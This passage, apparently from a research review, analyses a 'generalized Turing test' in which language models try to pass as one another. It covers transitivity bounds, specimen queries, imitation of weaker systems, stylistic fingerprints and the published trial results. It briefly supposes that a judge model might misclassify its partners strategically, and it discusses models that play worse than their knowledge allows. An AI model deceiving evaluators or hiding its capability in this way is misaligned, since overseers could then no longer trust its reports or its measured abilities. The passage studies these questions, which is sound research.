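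Small shortfalls below ½ also matter. If B can be right as little as ½ − κ of the time in these games, the bound grows by κ(1/ζ − 1), as it does with a single judge. At ζ = 0.1 that is 9κ, so a shortfall of 0.01 uses up 0.09 of a total tolerance of 0.1. Ordinary errors could cause such a shortfall, and so could deception, since a judge might misclassify its partners strategically, as Mitropolsky and colleagues note.

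An experimenter who keeps the transcripts can avoid this problem by using only the games in which B told its partner to act as C. B's advantage in those games estimates P′ − ½ directly, without the assumption about the other games or the division by ζ. The estimate is also more precise, even though it uses fewer games. At ζ = 0.1, using a tenth of the games makes the standard error about 3.2 times as large, whereas dividing the overall advantage by ζ makes it ten times as large. The worked case then needs about 8,000 games of each kind instead of 80,000, and about 800 of those 8,000 are recursive.

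### Closeness over a whole conversation

The weakest part of the printed proof is step 2, where C replaces B-as-C. The definition of γ compares the judges' next outputs in a given context, and errors in those outputs add up over a conversation.

A counterexample shows that the theorem fails if γ is a limit per message. Suppose C sends twenty questions, and each has a 1% chance of being a particular hard question. C rejects any partner that answers the hard question wrongly and otherwise accepts. B-as-C answers the hard question correctly when it is the partner, and when it judges, it behaves like C except that it never asks the hard question. A always gets the hard question wrong, whether it is acting as C or as B acting as C. In games where B does not recurse, B accepts everyone.

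B never catches A, and C never catches B, so α and β are zero. δ is also zero. The two judges' next messages differ by an L1 distance of at most 0.02, because C has a 1% chance of asking something that B-as-C never asks. The theorem therefore gives ε = 0.02. But C asks the hard question at least once in about 18% of its games (1 − 0.99²⁰), and C's advantage against A is half of that, about 0.09.

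Mitropolsky and colleagues partly address this in a note to the current proof. They point out that the definition covers any distribution of contexts, so the contexts can be complete transcripts of C's conversations. This shows that C and B-as-C would give nearly the same verdict on the same transcript, but their questions could still produce different transcripts, as they do in the counterexample.

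Counting the judge's messages repairs the proof. If the judge sends m messages, including its verdict, the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts is at most mγ/2. C's chance of being right can therefore exceed that of B-as-C by at most mγ/2, which should replace γ in the theorem. In the first version's trials, judges sent 5,332 messages across 1,547 games, an average of about 3.4, which would make the term about 1.7γ. With twenty messages the term is 10γ, which in the worked case is 0.25 instead of 0.025.

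Alternatively, γ can be the L1 distance between complete transcripts. In that case the cost of step 2 is only γ/2, and the theorem as stated holds with room to spare. The printed proof confuses the matter by writing the cost as twice the distance and then counting it only once in the next line. With γ defined over complete transcripts and the true cost of step 4, the bound improves to

ε = α/ζ + β + γ/2 + δ/2

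### How much the assumption on γ grants

The main obstacle to transitivity was that C might ask better questions than B. A small γ means that B can ask C's questions and reach C's verdicts whenever it acts as C. So the theorem assumes this ability rather than deriving it from B's success at passing as C, and nobody can fully test the assumption.

B could pass as C without having this ability. When C tests B, it mostly sees how B answers questions, not how B questions others. These skills can differ a lot within one system. In the first version's trials, GPT-5.4 fooled the other models more often than any other imitator did, in 91% of games on average, but it judged its own imitators correctly only 53% of the time. GPT-5.4 did not judge on another model's behalf in those trials, but its results give little reason to infer judging ability from success at imitation.

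The theorem still requires much less than full statistical imitation. As Mitropolsky and colleagues point out, A does not have to be statistically close to B, and B has to be close to C only as a judge. The assumption is also more plausible in the direction the theorem uses. If passing as C shows that B is at least as capable as C, then B is imitating a judge no more capable than itself.

But closeness also requires B to copy C's mistakes, which the proof doesn't need. Step 2 needs only a limit, γ′, on how much better C is than B-as-C at telling A-as-B-as-C from B-as-C. If B judges better than C, this holds with γ′ = 0, however different B's questions are from C's. Because γ′ limits a difference in success rates over whole games, it needs no factor for the number of messages. The tolerance becomes α/ζ + β + γ′ + δ/2.

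An experimenter can measure γ′ by having both judges question the same partners. But measuring it for A requires C to judge A-as-B-as-C, and it would be simpler to have C judge A-as-C. The weaker condition helps mainly when the experimenter has already compared the two judges on many other imitators and has reason to expect a similar result for A.

### The theorem of March 2026

Mitropolsky had published an earlier transitivity theorem in the March 2026 blog post, with an informal proof. It applies to a class of systems called T, and each system in the class must have two properties:

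- It is "Turing-aware": when it judges, it tells its partner to imitate each other system in the class with at least some fixed probability.
- It is "Turing-consistent": after an instruction to imitate a given system, its outputs have the same distribution whatever came earlier in the conversation.

The test also differs from the usual one in that the judge has a non-negligible probability of talking to a separate copy of itself during the game.

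The proof begins much like that of Theorem 3. B sometimes tells its partner to act as C. By consistency, A-as-B-as-C behaves exactly like A-as-C. If B could tell A-as-C apart from B-as-C, it would detect A's imitation whenever it sent the instruction, which contradicts A ≥ B. Mitropolsky then argues that C cannot tell A-as-C and B-as-C apart either. If C could, B could ask a fresh copy of itself to act as C, show the copy the transcript, and use the copy's reaction to identify the partner.

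The copy of B plays the same role as absorbing a component in Maurer's theory, since it turns B into a larger judge that contains a stand-in for C. But the stand-in, B-as-C, is only an imitation. The argument needs it to react to a transcript as C would, and B ≥ C does not guarantee that. The same assumption later appears explicitly as γ in Theorem 3. The transcript also contains B's questions, and C might have asked different ones. B could fix this by relaying messages between its partner and the copy, so that the copy chooses the questions.

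Mitropolsky admits another gap. The proof shows what B could do to catch A, but A ≥ B limits only what B actually does, and B may never consult its copy even though it is allowed to. Closing the gap would, according to the post, require some notion of a "basically competent" agent, which the post leaves undefined. Theorem 3 closes it by building the behaviour into ζ, the probability that B actually recurses and judges as C. The theorem also drops the copy and allows a small difference δ between direct and nested imitation, where consistency allowed none, but it must assume γ explicitly. The March theorem gives no formula for the final tolerance.

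Turing-awareness is also hard to satisfy in a large class, because it covers every possible target. If a judge sends at most one such instruction per game, its probabilities for the targets add up to at most one. In a class of nine systems, each judge has eight possible targets, so its probability for at least one of them is 1/8 or less, even if it runs a recursive test in every game. Theorem 3 requires B to recurse only for the C in the chain.

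### Chains of three or more links

Theorem 3 covers two links, and *The Generalized Turing Test* does not extend it to longer chains. Applying the theorem repeatedly gives a bound for a chain of any length, but the size of the bound depends heavily on the order in which the links are joined. The theorem divides the first tolerance, α, by ζ and adds the second, β, unchanged. The accumulated error should therefore be used as β, so that it is not repeatedly divided by ζ.

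Take a chain in which A passes as B, B as C, and C as D, each with tolerance α, and let ζ, γ and δ be the same throughout. Starting from the far end, the theorem first joins B to D through C, with tolerance α/ζ + α + γ + δ. It then joins A to D through B. The tolerance for A passing as B is still just α, so this step adds only another α/ζ + γ + δ. For k links the total is

ε = (k − 1)(α/ζ + γ + δ) + α

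Starting from the near end, the theorem first joins A to C through B, with the same tolerance of α/ζ + α + γ + δ. It then joins A to D through C. The accumulated error is now in the first place, so the theorem divides all of it by ζ:

new tolerance = old tolerance/ζ + α + γ + δ

With α = 0.001, ζ = 0.1 and γ = δ = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Links | Tolerance when joining from the far end | Tolerance when joining from the near end |
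|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 3.331 (empty) |
| 10 | 0.271 | empty |

The far-end bound stays below 0.5, and so rules something out, for up to 17 links, while the near-end bound rules nothing out at four links.

Joining from the far end requires every system between the first and the last to be a recursive judge for the last one, so both B and C must sometimes tell their partners to act as D. Joining from the near end requires each of these systems to be a recursive judge only for the next one, so B judges for C and C for D. B can then reach D's test only by acting as C and, in that role, telling its partner to act as D. This happens in about ζ² of its games, or one in a hundred here, which is why the near-end bound contains a term α/ζ².

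To get a tolerance of 0.1 over three links from the near end with ζ = 0.1, each link would need something like α = 0.0004 and γ = δ = 0.0025. Reducing α alone would not be enough, because the theorem also divides the γ and δ of the first join by ζ. Even with α = 0, the original values of γ and δ give a tolerance of 0.22.

Other orders fall between these extremes. In a chain of four links from A to E, the theorem can join A to C and C to E separately, then join the two halves through C. The result is 0.031/0.1 + 0.031 + 0.02 = 0.361. This order relaxes only the requirement on B, which has to recurse for its neighbour C instead of for E. C and D must still recurse for E.

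The far-end order also needs γ to be small between distant systems, since B has to judge as D would. The experimenter has to check this separately, because measurements on neighbours do not establish it. Even if B judges almost exactly like C when acting as C, and C judges almost exactly like D when acting as D, B may judge quite differently from D when told directly to act as D. Adding the two distances covers only B acting as C acting as D. The same gap between nested and direct imitation undermines Proposition 1.

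## Checking that a system can imitate another on instruction

The theorems assume that telling A to act as B produces a usable imitator, and address only how its errors add up. In practice, the instruction can fail because A has too little information about B, cannot hide abilities and habits that B lacks, or refuses to keep up the imitation. It can also fail when the judge tells A to act as C while it is already acting as B, because A must then imitate B imitating C.

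Any of these can stop A from passing as B, which breaks the chain and may leave a more capable system unranked. It is worse if A passes as B and B passes as C, but A fails to pass as C, because an experimenter who relies on the chain to skip that last test will never see the failure.

### Knowing the target

Since the instruction only names B, A must have learned about B from its training data. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested nine models from about the same period, nearly all public for at least six weeks, and inferred that the models had some exposure to one another. But if a model's weights stayed fixed after release, it learned nothing during those six weeks. It could have learned about another model only if that model, or an earlier version of it, came out before the first model's training data ended.

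An imitator with too little information about its target gives a generic or outdated impression of it. This favours newer systems in a ranking, because their training data can describe older systems but not the other way round. It can also break transitivity. A may have enough information to imitate B, and B enough to imitate C, while A has none about C. A then passes as B and B passes as C, but A cannot imitate C well. B would detect this only by telling A to act as C, as a recursive judge does.

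To deal with missing knowledge, Mitropolsky and colleagues define a version of the test in which A may first question a specimen, a fresh copy of B, and restart it any number of times. The questioning must end before the judge's first message. Otherwise A could forward all the judge's questions to the specimen and return its answers, imitating B perfectly without any ability of its own.

Their Proposition 4 says that passing without a specimen implies passing with one, provided the specimen does little harm. Suppose A passes as B with tolerance ε₁, and with probability at least 1 − ε₂ it does no worse when it has a specimen. Then A passes in the specimen version with tolerance

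ε₁ + ε₂/2

The harm is halved because A is the judge's partner in only half the games. If ε₁ is 0.05 and the specimen spoils at most a tenth of A's imitations, the new tolerance is 0.10. A can end the questioning at once and ignore the specimen, but to meet the condition it has to recognise when it would do better that way.

The converse fails (Proposition 5). Suppose B stores a password, asks every partner for it, and tells it to anyone who asks. If A can imitate everything else about B, it can imitate B perfectly by asking the specimen for the password. Without a specimen, A lacks the password, so B accepts all its own copies and rejects A every time. The advantage is then ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5, the maximum.

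A specimen helps only with secrets that the target reveals. Suppose B stores a million random questions with random answers and tests each partner on one of them. A can learn some of the answers from the specimen, but it will almost certainly be tested on a question it did not ask. Mitropolsky and colleagues leave more sophisticated password attacks as an open problem.

The paper also does not prove a transitivity theorem for the specimen version, and the proof of Theorem 3 does not carry over directly. Suppose C has a password, and B passes as C because a specimen of C revealed it. When B later judges A and tells its partner to act as C, even a genuine copy of B will fail, because that copy never met a specimen of C. The B that passed as C and the B in the recursive test are therefore different imitators, so their errors cannot simply be added. Repairing the proof would require adding a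 stage to the recursive test for questioning a specimen of C.

### What specimens did in practice

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 945 trials with specimens. They ran 25 for each pairing among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including each model with itself, and 10 for every other pairing. The imitator could send the specimen up to 20 messages, and the transcript stayed in the imitator's context during the test.

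Gemini imitated Opus much better with a specimen. In the main trials, which had no specimen, Opus accepted 39 of 40 copies of itself and 18 of 40 imitations by Gemini, an advantage of about 0.26. With a specimen, Opus could hardly tell Gemini's imitations from copies of itself. But Gemini was worse at imitating Mistral Large with a specimen, and Ministral 8B was worse at imitating Qwen3 32B with one.

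Specimens did not help overall. Averaged over the nine models, imitators fooled the other models in 61% of games with a specimen and 63% without. Gemini's rate rose from 73% to 79%, while Ministral 8B's fell from 38% to 19%. Results for single pairs are uncertain because, with ten trials of each kind, the standard error of an advantage can be as high as 0.11.

The researchers read ten transcripts from pairs in which the specimen had made the imitation worse. The imitators had sometimes reduced the specimen's behaviour to a checklist, a slogan or a caricature, which made them easier to detect. The researchers read only bad cases, so the transcripts suggest a cause but do not show how common it is. The explanation is plausible, because a few replies do not show which features are typical of the target and which belong to one conversation. The researchers accept that the condition in Proposition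 4 fails for some current models.

In a smaller experiment, Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the number of specimen queries at between one and eight for five pairs. The important change often came with the first query. Gemini passed as Opus every time with one or more queries, but not without any. Further queries sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A model could have packed many questions into one query, but none did. They also define a stricter form of passing, which requires the advantage to become negligible as the number of queries grows. The advantage did not decline steadily in these runs.

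How the imitator receives the specimen's replies may also matter. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model that takes over a conversation from another model drifts towards that model's style without being told to. Tian had one model write the first four replies of a conversation and another write the last four. A text classifier with a false-alarm rate of about 5% detected DeepSeek 97% of the time when DeepSeek wrote the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, the detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

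Tian's experiment puts the earlier replies in the model's history as if the model had written them, while the specimen trials present them as messages from someone else. An experimenter could instead present the specimen's replies as the imitator's own earlier turns, which might produce less caricature.

### Imitating a weaker system

A ranking by capability requires strong systems to pass as weaker ones, which means making the weaker system's mistakes. Language models are bad at this when given only an instruction.

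Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on 750 reading questions. The pupils in the comparison group answered 68.7% correctly. Six models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, although the prompt said the student may not always be right. In each model family compared, the more capable model was further from the pupils.

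A judge could exploit this by asking ten questions and accepting any partner that gets at least one wrong. If the answers are independent, the judge would accept a pupil of average accuracy about 98% of the time and the highest-scoring model about 14% of the time. The advantage would be about 0.42.

*Capability Inversion* (Gans, 2025) argues that a test can catch an AI system imitating people in two ways. The system may fall short of people's skill, since it can do worse than its best but not better, or it may overestimate their skill and do "suspiciously well". Greatly overestimating people's skill in even one subject is enough to stop it from consistently passing the best possible test. Such mistakes may persist because examples of success teach a system little about how people fail.

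The result depends on how well the test is designed. When the target is also the judge, it may be too weak to detect that its partner is doing too well. In the main trials of Mitropolsky and colleagues, Ministral 8B accepted all 25 of its own copies and 23 of 25 imitations by the larger Qwen3 32B, an advantage of only 0.04. With a stronger judge, some links like this would probably fail.

Imitating ignorance is harder in long conversations. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated children that teachers practice with. Each child had a profile listing what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. The study used 130 transcripts that each contained at least one departure from the profile, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often departures happen. In the subtraction and science exercises, most departures involved knowledge or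 methods that the child should not have had.

They then recreated some of these situations. In the subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3-chat departed from the profile again in 62% of runs when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the preceding conversation. In the science exercise, it did so in 22% of runs with only the last question and in 33% to 47% with the conversation. An imitation that works on single questions may therefore fail in a real test.

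Stronger models generally did better in this study, whereas Balog and Bakken found the opposite. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues described the child's misconceptions in detail, which gave models that followed instructions well more detail to use. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GPT-5.3-chat, because it had already got all the recreated cases wrong. More reasoning effort did not consistently help, and in longer conversations it was associated with slightly more departures.

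A judge can also challenge a mistake the imitator makes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined whether models playing characters from earlier periods would defend false beliefs of the time. Models fine-tuned on a persona defended them only 14% of the time, often backing down while staying in character. Deeper character training raised this to 62% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42% for Qwen 3 8B. If the target would insist on its mistake, asking "are you sure?" may expose an imitator that backs down.

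### Matching a level and matching particular errors

An imitator can make as many errors as its target but make them on different questions. Balog and Bakken tested this by changing correct answers to incorrect ones at random until a model's average score matched the pupils'. They also tried limiting the model's memory. In one version, the model noted at most four facts from the text, lost access to the text, and answered every question from its notes. In another, it was given each question first and noted at most two relevant facts.

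The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The correlation measures how closely the questions that were hard for the simulated pupils match those that were hard for real ones.

| Method | Gap in average accuracy | Correlation of question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.279 | 0.24 |
| Random errors added | about 0 | near 0 |
| Four facts noted before seeing the questions | 0.037 | 0.30 |
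| Two facts noted for each question | 0.238 | 0.46 |
| A second group of real pupils | 0.026 | 0.90 |

No method came close to the real pupils on both measures. A judge that only counts correct answers would accept the model with random errors, but a judge that knows which questions the target finds hard would not. If the first judge tests A's imitation of B and the second tests its imitation of C, A can pass as B and still fail as C.

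*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) requires a simulated student's errors to follow from stated gaps in its knowledge. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) estimates what a particular learner knows and predicts that learner's next answer, instead of relying on role-play. On three sets of real answers, its simulated distribution of accuracy was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real one than the best competing method's. But the system was built for this task, so its success does not show that a language model could do the same on instruction.

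Chess offers cleaner evidence, because millions of recorded games come with the players' ratings. Weakening an ordinary chess program does not make it play like a weaker person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that one version of the program Leela chose the same move as human players 40% of the time, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The researchers therefore built Maia, a set of networks each trained on human games at one rating level. *Maia-2* (2024) combined the levels in a single network that takes the players' ratings as input.

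*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of human moves in a test on 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

These figures do not directly measure how well a program would pass as a human player. People vary their moves, so even a perfect imitator would often choose a different move from the one in the record. Suppose a player chooses one move in a position 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A program that always plays the first move matches the player in 60% of cases, while a program that copies the player's probabilities exactly matches in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The perfect imitator scores lower, even though a judge who sees the position several times can easily detect the program that never varies its move.

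Maia and Maia-2 also imitate a population of players at a given level, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out. Imitating one person takes much more data. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers who retrained Maia on individual players improved its predictions by four to five percentage points, but the method needed at least 5,000 games per player and did not work with about 1,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of about two points from 20 games, by starting from a model of similar players. Likewise, a short talk with a specimen may be enough to learn its general level but not its particular errors.

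Training on weak players' games can produce a stronger player. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models trained only on games by players below a certain rating. The models played better than those players when they chose their most likely moves. Different players make different mistakes, and choosing the most popular move filters out many of those mistakes. A model that imitates a weak target should therefore sample each move or answer as often as the target would choose it.

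A system that successfully imitates a weak player may still have the knowledge to play better. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ratings. Simple classifiers applied to the network's internal state could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 can play worse than its knowledge allows because its training rewarded it for predicting human mistakes. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

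### Losing its own habits

An imitator has to hide its own style as well as its abilities. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that could tell with 97.1% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. The differences persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that altering surface features and vocabulary weakened these traces but did not remove them.

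The models in those two studies were not trying to pass as each other. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) asked six models to imitate individual authors' short product reviews. Most struggled, and their texts kept words and phrases typical of the model that wrote them. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but Gupta and Ishihara warn against mistaking reused text for imitation of an author's style.

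Tian asked models to flip a coin or pick a random digit, and found that their choices still identified them after they had adopted another model's writing style. With thresholds suited to the length of the conversation, these questions detected at least 89% of substitutes.

But Tian also found that a long conversation can change a genuine model's choices. When asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 94% of the time in fresh conversations, but most often chose 7 after a long one. A judge that expected 3 would then reject a real Gemma. In an imitation test, the instruction and any example transcript could have a similar effect, so an experimenter should give both to B and have it imitate itself. If B fails, other systems' failures are at least partly due to the set-up.

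Shared habits can hide a problem in a chain. If A and B have the same favourite phrases, those phrases won't help B detect A. When imitating C, B may drop the phrases while A keeps them. A then passes as B, and B passes as C, but C detects A's imitation.

### Keeping up the pretence

An imitator may have the necessary knowledge and skill but still reveal its identity. In one game described by Mitropolsky and colleagues, the judge asked Opus, which was imitating Gemini, for a haiku about its true identity. Opus wrote one that ended "Claude beneath the veil". In another game, Gemini was imitating Opus and admitted to exaggerating its Claude-like behaviour. The Opus judge accepted this as the kind of honest reflection it expected from Claude. So a confession does not always make an imitation fail, particularly if the target is known for being candid.

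Perhaps more often, the imitator stays in character but will not go as far as the target would. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in simulated stories and compared each character's choices with the model's choices without the character description. In about three choices out of four, the model's usual behaviour was already acceptable for the character. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. Interviews within the story confirmed that the model still had the character's persona, so asking an imitator about its role is a poor test of whether it will act accordingly.

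If A fails because it is unwilling, the failure says little about its capability. An experimenter can look for the cause by giving A the same questions in three ways:

1. A answers as itself.
2. A predicts what B would answer.
3. A answers while acting as B.

If A predicts B's answers correctly but does not give them when acting as B, A knows how B answers but has trouble playing the role. If A's predictions are wrong, it probably lacks knowledge of B. If A, responding as itself, cannot answer a question that B answers correctly, it may lack the ability, although a refusal would need a separate check.

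### Roles inside roles

Theorem 3 assumes that A imitates C at least as well when told to do so directly as when given the nested instruction to imitate B imitating C, apart from a small allowance δ. This would hold if A just dropped the role of B. But none of the trials Mitropolsky and colleagues describe used nested instructions, and experiments of this kind are scarce. The researchers also say that nobody designed or trained the nine models to start recursive tests, and that they do not claim the models meet the theorem's assumptions.

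The closest evidence comes from models that change roles during a conversation. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) gave vision-language models one personality and then the opposite one. The new personality usually took over but was weaker than it would have been on its own. For example, an instruction to show little openness produced a score of 1.0 on a personality questionnaire when it came first and 2.3 when it followed the opposite instruction. Here the second role replaced the first, whereas in nested imitation A is supposed to play C as B would.

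Leftover traces of B would not necessarily violate the assumption in Theorem 3. If they make A-as-B-as-C less convincing, then A-as-C does better, which the theorem allows. The repaired version of Proposition 1 is stricter because it counts any difference between A-as-C and A-as-B-as-C. The assumption in Theorem 3 fails only if the direct instruction works worse than the nested one, which could happen if A refuses a direct request to impersonate C but agrees to it as part of playing B.

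It is also unclear which role A falls back on when its instructions conflict. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied agents whose persona was no longer in the system-level instructions but still appeared in the conversation, and found that a model could represent the persona internally without speaking as it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined the internal features of language models playing four personas and found that much of the default assistant remained in each persona, but not in characters in a story. If other models work similarly, A told to play B and then C may be managing three roles, including its own.

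An experimenter can measure the difference between nested and direct imitation by having C judge both A-as-C and A-as-B-as-C. With 3,200 games of each kind, the standard error of the difference in rejection rates is at most 0.0125, half the δ of 0.025 in the earlier example. This experiment already includes the direct test of A against C, so it is mainly useful on a sample of systems, to learn whether the assumption is reasonable for similar systems.

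## Running the imitation test on language models

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran the test on nine language models in 2026 and published their prompts and settings. Anyone with paid access to the models can repeat the test with a short program, but the results suggest some changes to the method.

### How to run it

To find out whether A passes as B, the experimenter runs one set of games in which B judges genuine copies of itself and another in which B judges A. Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the size of each set in advance, which estimates the same advantage as tossing a coin before each game. A single game has five steps:

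1. Start a fresh copy of B, with no earlier conversation, as the judge. Tell it that it will talk to another agent and has to work out whether that agent is the same type of model as itself. It can ask whatever it likes for as long as it likes, but it must not give a verdict in its first message. It ends the game by writing 1 for "same" or 0 for "different" between two answer tags.
2. Collect the judge's first message.
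3. Start the partner, also with no earlier conversation. A genuine copy of B gets the judge's first message and nothing else. A gets an instruction that names B, explains that the judge is an instance of B and is looking for imitators, and tells A to convince the judge that it is B too. The judge's first message comes at the end of this instruction, in quotation marks.
4. Pass messages between the two until the judge gives its verdict. Mitropolsky and colleagues allowed the judge up to 40 turns, but no game went beyond ten rounds.
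5. Save the verdict, the full transcript and the name of the company that served each model.

If the judge accepts a share q of its own copies and a share f of A's imitations, the estimated advantage is

d(A,B) = ½(q − f)

Every estimate for a system that imitates B uses the same q, so a lucky run of games against genuine copies shifts all those estimates together.

The paper gives no separate prompt for the genuine copy. If the researchers gave it the imitator's prompt with its own name, q measures how well B imitates B, and q could be lower if B overacts. The judge's prompt also leaves out how many partners are genuine and the fact that the others are pretending, so a judge may start out much too trusting or much too suspicious.

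Judges sometimes gave a verdict in their opening message despite the instruction, and Mitropolsky and colleagues counted these verdicts. The partner had not yet replied, so the verdict could not depend on who the partner was. Counting these games pulls d towards zero and makes passing easier, so it would be better to rerun them.

All requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards each one to a company hosting the model. Several companies may host the same open model, so a judge and its supposed copy can come from different hosts. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) put simple questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", to 96 hosted versions of 13 open models. In 92 cases the answers best matched the model on the label, but one version sold as Llama 4 Maverick was actually Gemma 4. Of the 96 versions, 22 differed measurably from other hosted versions of the same model, partly because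 some hosts had reasoning turned on and others did not.

An experimenter should choose one host per model and turn off automatic switching between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends sampling each host repeatedly with fixed prompts and settings and comparing the answers statistically before claiming that two hosts serve the same model.

Hidden information can also expose an imitator. GPT-5.4 told Parikh the correct date even though Parikh had sent no system prompt, so something else had supplied the date. A GPT-5.4 judge could identify an imitator that lacks the date just by asking for it, but this would not measure the imitator's capability.

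### The main trials

Mitropolsky and colleagues chose nine models in late April 2026: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B. Each model judged all nine, including itself, giving 81 combinations of judge and partner. The researchers ran 2,160 trials in total, with 40 for each of the nine combinations among Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini and 25 for each of the other 72. Developers have since released stronger models, including those announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

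The table shows how often each of the three leading models accepted its partner, with the resulting advantage in brackets. A few totals are below 40 because the researchers removed games in which their program misread a quoted answer tag as a verdict.

| Judge and target | Accepted its own copies | Accepted GPT-5.4 | Accepted Gemini | Accepted Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | – | 2 of 38 (0.06) | 1 of 40 (0.08) |
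| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 28 of 40 (0.125) | – | 17 of 40 (0.26) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 (−0.01) | 18 of 40 (0.26) | – |

GPT-5.4 fooled Opus in every game. When Opus imitated GPT-5.4, it succeeded in only one of 40 games, but the advantage against it was just 0.08, so Opus still passes as GPT-5.4 at a tolerance of 0.10.

### Judges that reject their own copies

Opus passes because GPT-5.4 also rejected most of its own copies. The advantage is half of q − f, so it cannot exceed half of q, which is 0.09 for GPT-5.4. A program that replied "hello" to every message would therefore pass as GPT-5.4 at that tolerance. When Mitropolsky and colleagues reworded the prompts, GPT-5.4 accepted none of 19 copies of itself, and by that result any program would pass as GPT-5.4 even with zero tolerance.

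If q is no more than 2ε, every system passes, so an experimenter should always report q alongside d. A high q alone is not enough, since a judge like Ministral 8B may accept nearly all imitations too.

Other models have shown caution like GPT-5.4's. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, and each was asked about every text whether it was the author. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost always answered no. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning was that it was unsure and should not claim authorship without certainty. GPT-5.4 may have a similar habit, although a judge in the imitation test can ask questions, while these models were given only a finished text.

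When Bai and colleagues asked the models to pick which of the ten had written a text, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, which is close to chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model.

Other researchers had reported that models can recognise their own writing. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that the results depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions and code. Models generally did better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one at a time. They also did better when the texts appeared in a user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies. The imitation test is closest to judging a single text in a user's message.

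The models also tended to pick the better text as their own. For a given model and type of task, differences in rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in how well the model recognised its own text. Most models still did better than chance against models with an equal rating, so quality was not the whole explanation.

This habit could distort an imitation test. If B treats a good answer as a sign that its partner is B, a strong imitator can pass by answering well, even if it sounds nothing like B. The results would then agree with ordinary benchmarks for a reason that has little to do with imitation.

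St. Amand and colleagues also showed that a small amount of training can change which text a model recognises as its own. They fine-tuned three models to identify their own text, and the improvement generally carried over to other ways of asking. They also trained two of the models to claim a different model's text, and this carried over too. A developer could therefore change which systems pass as B by training B as a judge, without changing B's other abilities.

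Recognising one's own style is different from keeping track of who said what in a conversation. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message, and asked the model who had written it. Only seven of 25 open-weight models reliably recognised the message labelled as their own. Keeping track of speakers doesn't help in the imitation test, because a genuine copy's replies reach the judge as messages from someone else.

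One way to prevent a judge from rejecting everyone is to show it both partners and ask which is genuine. Jones and Bergen used this format with people. Suppose the judge forms a separate opinion of each partner, picks the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. Its chance of being right is

q(1 − f) + ½[qf + (1 − q)(1 − f)] = ½ + ½(q − f)

This equals ½ + d, so the two formats give the same number for such a judge. A judge that compares the two partners directly can do better, and St. Amand and colleagues' results suggest that it often would. GPT-5.4 would then have to look for differences between the partners instead of rejecting each one because it isn't certain.

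### What the judges asked

Mitropolsky and colleagues used a set of rules to classify the judges' questions in 2,817 of their 3,105 trials, a total that includes trials in which the imitator could first question a specimen. They counted a question as substantive if it involved mathematics, logic, science, coding, facts or a request for an explanation. A second category covered identity and style, including formatting, policies, following instructions exactly and remarks about oneself.

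The model judges asked at least one substantive question in 62.6% of the classified trials and at least one question about identity or style in 88.5%. They asked both kinds in 55.4%, so they asked only substantive questions in just 7.2%. They tested knowledge and reasoning far more often than the human judges in Jones and Bergen's games, who mostly made small talk.

These counts of what a judge asked don't show why it reached its verdict. For example, a judge could ask a mathematics question, get the right answer, and still reject its partner for using too many bullet points.

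### How long the judge should ask

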